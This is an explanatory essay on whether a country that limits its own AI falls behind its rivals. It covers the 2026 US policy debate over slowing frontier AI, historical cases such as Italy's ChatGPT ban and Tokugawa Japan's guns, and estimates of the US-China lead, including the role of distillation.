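# Whether a country that limits its own AI falls behind its rivals

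## The argument and its steps

A unilateral limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a restriction that one country adopts while its rivals adopt nothing similar. The usual objection is that the rivals will carry on anyway, so the limit only weakens the country that adopts it. In one version, a government limits AI so that its citizens keep the skills they gain from doing work themselves, but faster-moving countries overtake it and its citizens lose those skills anyway.

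In September 2026 senior American officials objected that a country that limits its own AI falls behind its rivals. They were answering Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main competitors, backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

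President Donald Trump replied the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). In a television interview that weekend, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if the government began to regulate AI development, "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that there could be no moratorium, meaning a legal halt to development, because the United States would lose its edge to China, with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

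Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI relations with China, had put the argument most starkly on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay came out. If China were to pull away on AI, he said, "then nothing else would matter", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that after the essay he told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, and that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" held the technology.

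Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported, but Johnson and Bessent did not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. Johnson said that companies should slow down if they wanted to. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) covers an interview in which Bessent said that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to". The remedy he proposed was legal liability for whatever the companies build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Accepting voluntary slowdowns is hard to reconcile with the competitive argument, because if all the leading American companies agreed to slow down together, China would gain just as much as it would under a law with the same effect. Officials could answer that a voluntary slowdown is easier to reverse, or that commercial rivalry would keep it small. But those arguments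 are about who should decide, and concern about China does not settle that question.

The officials did not reject every rule. Johnson favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers, and by early October the administration planned to propose an emergency AI notification system to China (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

An earlier proposal had met the same reply. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objected, among other things, that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, where other countries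 would go on gaining advances, know-how and jobs. The signatories had wanted a pause that covered "all key actors", so this objection applied more to their fallback, a moratorium by a single government, than to their first request.

Others have extended the argument to regulation in general. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, leaders of its prosperity programme warned that heavy regulation could drive talent and investment to rival countries. They compared American caution with China's resistance to railways and factories in the nineteenth century. To address AI's effect on jobs, they advised retraining workers rather than slowing AI.

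### The six steps

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. The limit slows the country that adopts it.
2. Its rivals do not slow down.
3. The resulting gap lasts, or grows.
4. The gap turns into lost income, security or influence.
5. The country then also loses whatever the limit protected, human skill included.
6. So the country should not adopt the limit.

The first five steps are predictions, which evidence about technology, trade and the behaviour of governments can make more or less likely. Step 6 is a value judgment. It needs a further assumption, which officials rarely state, that a country's position relative to its rivals matters more than whatever the limit was for.

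How much the argument relies on that assumption depends on step 5. If step 5 is true, and a country that keeps AI out of its schools to protect its pupils' learning ends up with neither the learning nor the wealth, then the limit fails by its supporters' own standard and hardly anyone would defend it. If step 5 is false, and the pupils do learn more while the country slips from second to fifth in some ranking of technological power, then the citizens have a real choice to make, and evidence about China can't settle it. Step 5 also looks doubtful for some of the dangers that worried Amodei. If a country's own laboratories might lose control of a system they are building, slowing them lowers that particular danger whether or not a foreign laboratory creates another one.

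Step 2 could mean that a rival will press on whatever happens, or that it will press on only because it expects the other side to cheat. These claims call for different policies, since an agreement might change the second rival's behaviour but not the first's. Such suspicion does exist. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who expected no American company actually to slow down and thought they all wanted others to slow while they continued. American officials say much the same about China.

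People often treat being behind (step 3) and being beaten (step 4) as the same thing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and then asks what it means to lead: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. A lead of several years could matter little if factories, energy, engineers and alliances count for more than the quality of the best model. Using even a brief lead during a war could matter a great deal.

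Each step depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five empirical steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). The 80 percent is only an illustration, and a low result does not refute the argument. A one-in-three chance of permanent subordination to a hostile power would be reason enough to reject most limits, but the same chance of slightly slower growth would not. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to say how large the loss would be, as well as how likely.

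### What it means to be behind

The frontier is the group of the most capable AI models at a given time, and journalists often call the companies that build them frontier labs. Building these models takes compute, the computing power that comes mainly from specialised chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models, which helps explain why Bessent wants to keep other countries from getting advanced chips.

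The gap between a leader and a follower can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. The time lag is how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability. The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is at a given moment, on some stated measure. If the leader's capability doubles every D months and the follower trails by L months on the same path, the ratio is 2 raised to the power L/D. With a six-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three. If progress sped up in this way, an analyst measuring the lag could correctly report that the gap had not changed, while one measuring the ratio could correctly report that it had doubled.

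The size of the American lead also depends on the measure. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cited a White House figure that the United States holds 74 percent of the world's compute, while Qi cited a Stanford University estimate that the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent.

Human capital, the skill and knowledge that make people's work productive, is slower to replace than a lead in AI models. A company can copy a model in minutes, but a surgeon trains for a decade or more, and a generation that never learns a skill cannot teach it to the next. This is a reason to protect skills before they are lost. It also strengthens the objection, because a country that lost its competitive industries might not be able to pay for such long training.

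### Three kinds of limit

A development limit restricts training models and doing research on them. A release limit restricts making finished models available. A use limit restricts what people in the country may do with AI. The competitive argument applies much more strongly to some of these limits than to others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists three measures that Amodei hoped governments might adopt together, which illustrate the difference if one country adopts them alone.

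A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be the hardest of the three to agree on. This is a development limit, and the objection applies to it in full. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the limit cuts its pace by a quarter, while the follower keeps to the leader's old pace. The leader then loses a quarter of a month for every month the limit lasts, so its lead is gone after two years.

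Compulsory tests before release work differently. If testing takes two months and the company keeps training the next model meanwhile, each model reaches customers two months late, but the delays do not accumulate. The company loses some sales and therefore some money for research. The delay may also slow the follower. Bessent told the House committee that Chinese developers distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' outputs. They cannot easily do that to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

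Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. A country that adopted this limit alone would lose almost no income, and its laboratories could keep improving their models. Broader use limits reduce income more. One proposal would cap the accuracy of AI so that people keep learning for themselves, which could lower the output of every firm that relies on AI. Even then, the country's developers could stay at the frontier and sell their best models abroad. The country would lose competitiveness through its workers' lower productivity, a different route from the one Trump and Johnson described.

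### The strong claim and the weak one

The strongest version of the argument assumes that a lead cannot be reversed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's policy of keeping advanced chips from China to the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would gain irreversible dominance. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a small lead could widen until no follower could catch up. The winner could then write the rules for everyone, and whatever the loser had protected would survive only with the winner's permission. On these assumptions, even a brief delay is too dangerous, and a modest probability of such an outcome is reason enough to reject most limits. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses a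 mathematical model of an AI race to make the point. In the model's terms, the remarks by Trump and Bessent amount to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for any agreement.

Bauschard raises a difficulty specific to the strong form. If AI becomes powerful enough to make armies, industries and alliances irrelevant, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. Assuming AI will be that powerful makes losing the race intolerable, but it also makes a careless victory more dangerous, so anyone who assumes it needs to compare the two dangers before concluding that speed is safer.

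The weaker claim is that a unilateral limit puts a country at some competitive disadvantage, and few people dispute it. Amodei wrote that not building AI could simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also accepts that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead, as Kumari notes. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, but he was defending a speed limit on self-improvement that the United States and its adversaries would accept together, as ABC News reported. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation.

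Estimates of how far a modest limit would set a country back can be very low. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from a blog sympathetic to AI safety, puts the combined effect of the concrete rules that safety advocates have sought at perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the race. This is one writer's rough estimate, and it does not cover a full halt. The essay says most people who want a halt want a mutual one. Pause AI, the most extreme group it discusses, asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

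## What happened to countries that limited a technology on their own

The estimate of 1 to 2 percent is a forecast, like the other figures Americans produced in 2026 for the losses from pacing (running frontier research below its maximum speed). But governments have limited technologies before while other countries carried on, and economists and historians have tried to estimate what the countries with limits lost. The cases here are Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, American limits on funding for stem cell research, Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, and the decline of gun-making in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603 to 1868. None of these cases involved a country at the frontier of AI slowing its own research, so they are only analogies, but they give some idea of how large the slowdown in step 1 has been in practice and what makes it larger.

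### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train AI models, and OpenAI risked a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide sales. Within days of the block, deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini said he hoped access would return quickly because "otherwise Italy will have a gap compared to all other European countries" (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks and let users object to the use of their data for training.

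Italy's ban limited the use of a product that was four months old. It is useful to economists because it came so suddenly that nobody had time to prepare. They studied it using a method called difference-in-differences, in which they measured how much something changed in Italy, subtracted the change in similar countries over the same days, and attributed the rest to the ban. The method works only if Italy would have changed by the same amount as the other countries without the ban.

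The most quoted number comes from a paper written while the ban was still in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects and publicly logs work on them. It reported that Italian output, measured by releases, fell by about 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. A release is a finished version of a program that other people can download. Only about 2.4 percent of the programmers published one on an average day, and the ban lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Total activity and the number of code changes did not change significantly.

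The same economists later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which had a different main finding. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the Monday to Thursday before the ban (27 to 30 March) with the same days a week later (3 to 6 April). The economists found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italian users closed fewer issues, the logged bugs and tasks that programmers work through. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10 percent more likely than expected to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain shrank over the following days. One possible reason for the initial gain is that novices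 had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise as wrong. The economists also could not rule out that ChatGPT had been a distraction.

Four days is a very short window for measuring software output, because people write, test and revise software over weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the eight weeks before Italy's ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. It compares users in Italy with users in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Italian output was 6.4 percent lower during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. Italian users also took up 8.4 percent fewer programming languages that were new to them, although that estimate is statistically weaker.

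Over four weeks, a 6.4 percent loss is about a day and a quarter of work per programmer. That average includes people who never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it lost more. The newest quarter of users lost 15.2 percent, or about three working days, and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned.

The two teams therefore found opposite effects on novices. The length of the window explains only part of this, because Bonabi and colleagues also estimated each week separately and found output about 8 percent lower in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mainly measured whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week, and the teams drew the line between novices and others in different places. Neither result is a good guide to Italian industry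 as a whole, since public GitHub projects include a lot of volunteer work and leave out most of the code that companies write for themselves.

Researchers disagree about which chatbots Italians could still use during the ban on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Bard, from Anthropic and Google, were still available. Bonabi and colleagues date the European launch of Bard to July 2023 and that of Claude to May 2024, which would have left Italians with no obvious alternative among the main chatbots. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as they type. If many had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot fully supports. Output fell 5.2 percent in those languages and 8.5 percent in the others, which is consistent with switching, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

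Many people also got around the block. On the first working day of the ban, the share of Italian Google searches about virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Use of the harder-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, rose by roughly 9 percent over the week. A ban that nobody could evade would therefore have caused losses at least as large as those measured. However, many companies forbid such tools on their own networks, so their employees would have had less chance to evade the ban.

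The share-price evidence suggests a much larger cost. Bertomeu and colleagues ranked Italian listed firms by how much of their work generative AI could do or assist, and matched them with European firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries. During the ban, the more exposed Italian firms underperformed by about 9 percent, with bigger losses among small and new companies. They did not rebound notably in the two months after ChatGPT came back. To check that exposed firms were not just more sensitive to bad news about Italy, the economists looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt, and found no similar pattern.

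Nine percent is too large a loss for the ban itself to explain. If a firm worth fifteen times its annual profit lost all its profit for a month, its value would fall by only about 0.6 percent. Investors must have been reacting to something else, and the economists suggest doubts about how Italy would regulate AI in future. If that is right, most of the loss came from those doubts, and a government that announced the length and purpose of a limit in advance might avoid much of it. The estimate may also be partly noise, since it comes from a small market over a few weeks. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, although listed firms tend to be large, and some may have gained when smaller unlisted rivals lost a cheap tool.

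The later journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. It compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so news about the companies could not account for any difference between them. The analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, a sign that investors were less well informed.

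We can't tell from Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT what a year-long ban would have done, or a ban on tools that a firm had built its whole operation around. People expected the service to return. Italy also did not fall behind in development, because it used ChatGPT but didn't make it. Italians had the same model as everyone else the afternoon the block ended.

### Stem cells: a limit on public money

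The American stem cell policy comes closer to a limit on development, because it restricted research in a field where the country was among the leaders. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on them to cell lines that already existed. Private and state money remained legal. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

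In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) traced every later article that cited the founding stem cell papers of 1998 to 2001 and noted which country its authors worked in. Simply counting American papers before and after 2001 would have shown little, since the field was young and growing everywhere. For comparison, they also traced citations to the founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was discovered at about the same time and was not affected by the 2001 policy. If American work on stem cells fell behind foreign work by more than American work on RNA interference did, the policy was the likely cause.

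By this measure, American output ran 35 to 40 percent below the level expected without the restriction. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The United States caught up from 2004 to 2007, while the restriction was still in force. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely because they found other sources of money, and teams with foreign partners had suffered less in the first place. Researchers at less prestigious American universities, who had no other funding or foreign partners, did worse.

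Individual scientists found that the limit took up their time. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California told The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field. Working on newer cell lines meant raising private money and then setting up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in the same magazine, argued instead that the limit had increased funding worldwide by prompting state governments, companies and philanthropists to step in. The citation evidence fits both accounts if they describe different periods, because it shows a steep drop followed by a recovery funded by these other sources.

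Citations show who publishes research that builds on earlier research, but not who develops treatments, founds companies or holds patents, and a country might recover in one of these areas and not in the others. The comparison with RNA interference also depends on the two fields otherwise spreading across countries in the same way. If American laboratories were unusually quick to take up RNA interference, the method overstates the damage to stem cell research.

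Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work round a funding limit most readily when a field is exciting, when other money exists and when they reject the reason for the rule. Many AI researchers would find their field exciting and reject the reason for a limit. But American stem cell research was saved by private money, and a legal limit on AI development would apply directly to the private companies that do most frontier AI research. The stem cell case is therefore a good guide to the effects of ending government funding but a poor guide to the effects of a ban.

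### Europe: crops and chatbots

Europe's limits on genetically modified crops have lasted longer than either of these and cover private companies. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has let member states ban their farmers from growing approved varieties, which most have done. Nearly all the genetically modified crops that European farmers have grown are a single insect-resistant maize, most of it in Spain. But the EU kept importing genetically modified crops, and its livestock eat large amounts of soya from North and South America, much of it genetically modified.

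It is hard to estimate how much Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops cost its farmers. American growers adopted the new seeds quickly, but European and American farms also differ in climate, pests and subsidies, so a simple comparison of yields is a poor measure of the seeds' effect. The early varieties mostly reduced insect damage and made weeds easier to kill, and the value of those benefits varies widely from place to place.

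The effect on research is clearer. Field trials of genetically modified crops in the EU fell steeply after the late 1990s. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stopped developing crops meant only for European fields. Limits on planting these crops slowly limited their development too, because companies stopped investing in products that had little market in Europe. Research teams that have moved do not automatically return if the rules change.

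People disagree about whether something similar has happened to AI in Europe. Bard and Claude both launched a few weeks before the Italian ban, and on the dates that Bonabi and colleagues give, Europeans got Bard about four months late and Claude about fourteen months late. European rules, or uncertainty about them, may have put companies off, but the dates alone do not prove this, since companies also launch at home first for commercial reasons. Late access to chatbots also does not mean that Europe failed to build them.

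The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, cannot have caused Europe's lag in building AI, because the leading developers were already American and Chinese when it came into force in August 2024, though it may help to prolong that lag. The General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law behind the Italian ban, has applied since 2018, so its timing does not rule it out as a cause. But part of Europe's weakness is older than both laws. DeepMind, the most successful AI laboratory founded in Europe, sold itself to Google in 2014, when it needed far more money and computing power than it could find at home. One company is weak evidence about a continent, but the sale suggests that a shortage of capital and the size of American technology firms also held Europe back, and that lighter regulation would not have removed these causes.

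To separate these explanations properly, an economist would need a sudden change of rules in one European country but not in its neighbours, like the Italian ban. EU law mostly changes in all member states at once, with years of notice, and companies adjust before it takes effect. Anyone who cites Europe's position in AI as proof of what regulation costs, or that it costs nothing, is relying on a comparison with the United States, which differs from Europe in many other ways.

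### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

People who want to show that a society can turn down a powerful technology often cite Japan's rejection of guns. The example comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary from that year, Japan's firearms were arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575, but the country rejected them from 1637 until American warships arrived more than two centuries later. Perrin concluded that people can control technology and that an economy can prosper without growing. The reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) doubted that an episode in a feudal, closed country during a long peace could support such broad conclusions.

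Historians of Japan have since rejected the claim that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reviews the Japanese scholarship and finds that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to drive boar and deer off their crops. In Kumamoto, one of the domains into which Japan was divided, a survey of the main villages counted 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. After an uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from former rebels, but his successor returned them almost at once.

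Japan came to make fewer guns and improved them less. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the shogunate concentrated authorised production in one town, Nagahama, in 1607 and required its approval for sales. Gunsmiths in Sakai, another centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653. By about 1700, annual output there was around 500 by one count and under 50 by another. The Japanese had seen flintlocks, which fire more reliably than the older matchlocks, by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained curiosities. Roughly 150,000 to 200,000 firearms stayed in circulation, most of them old.

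Why this happened is still disputed. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, sets out the positions. Peter Lorge, a historian of warfare, holds that peace made further change in guns irrelevant. Conrad Totman, a historian of Japan, agreed that guns went out of style because war had ended. Alexander Astroth sides with Perrin on this one point, that the shogunate deliberately stopped manufacture and innovation to keep weapons from rival lords. The difference matters for any analogy. If Lorge and Totman are right, Japan merely stopped buying guns it no longer needed, which is not restraint. On Astroth's account, Japan did have a policy, but it was aimed at enemies within the country, and the shogunate could pursue it because no foreign power was threatening at the time.

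By the 1840s Japanese officials and scholars had become worried about coastal defence, but the shogunate was short of money and had few gunsmiths left. It had to let the regional lords rearm, including those it had spent two centuries trying to keep weak. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate signed a treaty the following year, and further treaties on unequal terms followed. In 1868 the shogunate fell to a coalition led by some of the lords who had rearmed.

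Tokugawa Japan is the only case here in which a rival exploited a technological gap by force, so it is probably the best example for those who argue that limiting a technology leaves a country behind. But there is no comparison case to show how Japan would have fared if it had kept improving its guns, and better guns would not have supplied the steam engines, shipyards and heavy artillery behind Perry's squadron. Japan had also limited foreign trade and contact since the 1630s, which kept out much more than weapons, so the outcome in 1853 can't be attributed to its limits on guns alone.

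After 1868, Japan's new government bought foreign technology as fast as it could, and in 1905, about half a century after Perry's arrival, Japan defeated Russia in a war. The country recovered, but the government that had imposed the limits had already fallen. A government weighing a limit on AI might care about that distinction more than its citizens do.

### What makes a loss last

The effects of a limit are easiest to measure when it starts suddenly in one place and similar places nearby don't adopt it. Such limits are usually narrow or short, so the best-measured cases are also the mildest. The long, broad limits, Europe's on genetically modified crops and Japan's on guns, have no good comparison. We therefore can't conclude from the measured cases alone that limits do little harm.

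The length of a limit matters, especially for limits on development. Italy could give up a tool for a month and pick up the newest version as soon as the ban ended, because others had kept improving it. A developer who stops has to recover lost research, and the longer the stop, the more of the field's knowledge is held by people elsewhere. This favours limits on use over limits on development, so long as the country can import what it later wants. But relying on imported models is risky, since the supplier can withdraw them.

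Whether researchers leave may matter more than how long the limit officially lasts. American stem cell scientists mostly stayed, kept working with foreign colleagues and found other funding, so the United States recovered before the policy ended. BASF moved its plant research to another continent. AI researchers are at least as mobile as either group, and a development limit that covered private companies would give them a stronger reason to leave. A government could reduce the loss by funding work that the limit allows, including safety research, but the funding would have to begin before researchers leave.

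In each case, a workaround reduced the damage from the limit but also defeated part of its purpose. Italians evaded the block, American scientists found private funds, and Europe imported the soya that it would not grow. A limit meant to keep a dangerous system from existing would have to prevent such workarounds, so it would probably do more damage than was measured in any of these cases. A rule to keep AI out of school examinations could tolerate many workarounds.

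A modest loss from limiting a technology becomes disastrous when a rival uses force, and history offers the least guidance on this risk. Japan fell two centuries behind in industry and arms before a foreign navy took advantage. In AI, the gap would be months or a few years. Whether a rival could use such a short gap in the same way depends on how fast it grows once it opens and what the rival does in the meantime.

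## What the rival does when the leader slows down

Step 2 of the argument, that rivals do not slow down, could be wrong about China even if Beijing tells its AI companies to go as fast as they can. Those companies might still lose speed if American companies slowed, because part of their progress depends on American models, chips and ideas. Whether Beijing would ever choose to slow is a question about bargaining between governments. How well Chinese companies could keep up their pace without a fast American industry ahead of them is a more technical question, and several analysts made numerical estimates in the autumn of 2026.

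### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. By that score, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

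The 2.7 percent gap that *Global Times* quoted makes the lead look trivial. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, traces it to the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which took it from a leaderboard called Arena. The gap was 17 percent in 2023. Arena shows people two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A percentage gap between such ratings means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the best models score about 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the stronger model about 56 percent of the time. Voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini by the same margin, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet the small model does quite a bit worse on some other tests. So two models can be nearly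 level on Arena and still be months apart on harder work.

The lag also varies with release dates. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this cast doubt on the usual estimates of a six to 12 month lead. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations Q&A that a joint American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of that swing reflects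 a real change in the lag, and some comes from changes to the index.

Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position has to be forecast, and the answer can be very different if either side changes speed. So we can't tell from a seven-month lag alone how long a leader that slowed down would stay ahead.

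Public release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a similar point about unreleased American models in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* and thought the gap might be widening.

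### What a follower gains by following

ChinaTalk compares a follower in AI to a cyclist who is drafting, or riding close behind another to meet less wind and keep up with much less effort. The follower can train its models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). It can adopt methods that the leader has already shown to work and skip the experiments that failed. A few months later, it can buy similar training data for much less. It can also read what the leader publishes, hire people who worked there, or steal from it.

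Distillation saves a lot of compute because of the way developers now train their best models. After a model has learned from text, they set it goals, such as solving a hard maths problem, and let it search for solutions by trial and error. American companies use more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that trains on the answers gets part of the benefit without doing the search itself. In an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest model.

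Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It is unclear how much this helped them. When Anthropic made its earlier accusations in February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the campaigns' impact was likely very mixed. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model and credits changes to the architecture. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distillation also helps less when the follower's model is small. In DeepSeek's own tests, the original model scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6 percent, and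 one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

Distillation also can't replace a company's own research. Epoch AI notes that developers still need large-scale trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning models, and they still spend heavily on experiments.

### The lead without distillation

If American compute creates the lead and drafting behind the leader keeps it small, a rough calculation can separate the two effects. The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk sets out the steps. The top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5.

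Sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate treats each doubling of relative compute as worth about 3.25 months. Separate evidence gives a similar answer. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that, as methods improve, the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability halves every two months on one way of averaging and every 2.9 months on another. A company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have to wait for four halvings, or about eight to 12 months. Some of this decline probably comes from training on better models' outputs, so it may already include some drafting.

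The 6.5 months for distillation rests on thinner evidence, mainly the results of DeepSeek's distillation experiments. The subtraction gives a lag close to the one Epoch AI observes, but this is a weak test because IFP knew roughly what that lag was when it made the estimate. IFP's report on automating AI research gives different inputs, with an American compute advantage of about ten to one and a lead of about eight months. It also cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead. The companies behind such estimates want the government's help against distillation, so they have a reason to estimate high. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington puts the gap at a smaller three to six months and thinks it could almost double without distillation. By these estimates, distillation shortens the gap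 by roughly three to seven months. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole shortens it by somewhat more.

The compute ratio depends on whether countries or labs are compared. The 16 to one figure is for top labs. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026, for the research group Forethought) uses about nine to one for the two countries, but only about 3.5 to one for a single leading American lab against a single Chinese one. For most questions about research speed, the comparison between individual labs matters most, because labs do not pool their chips.

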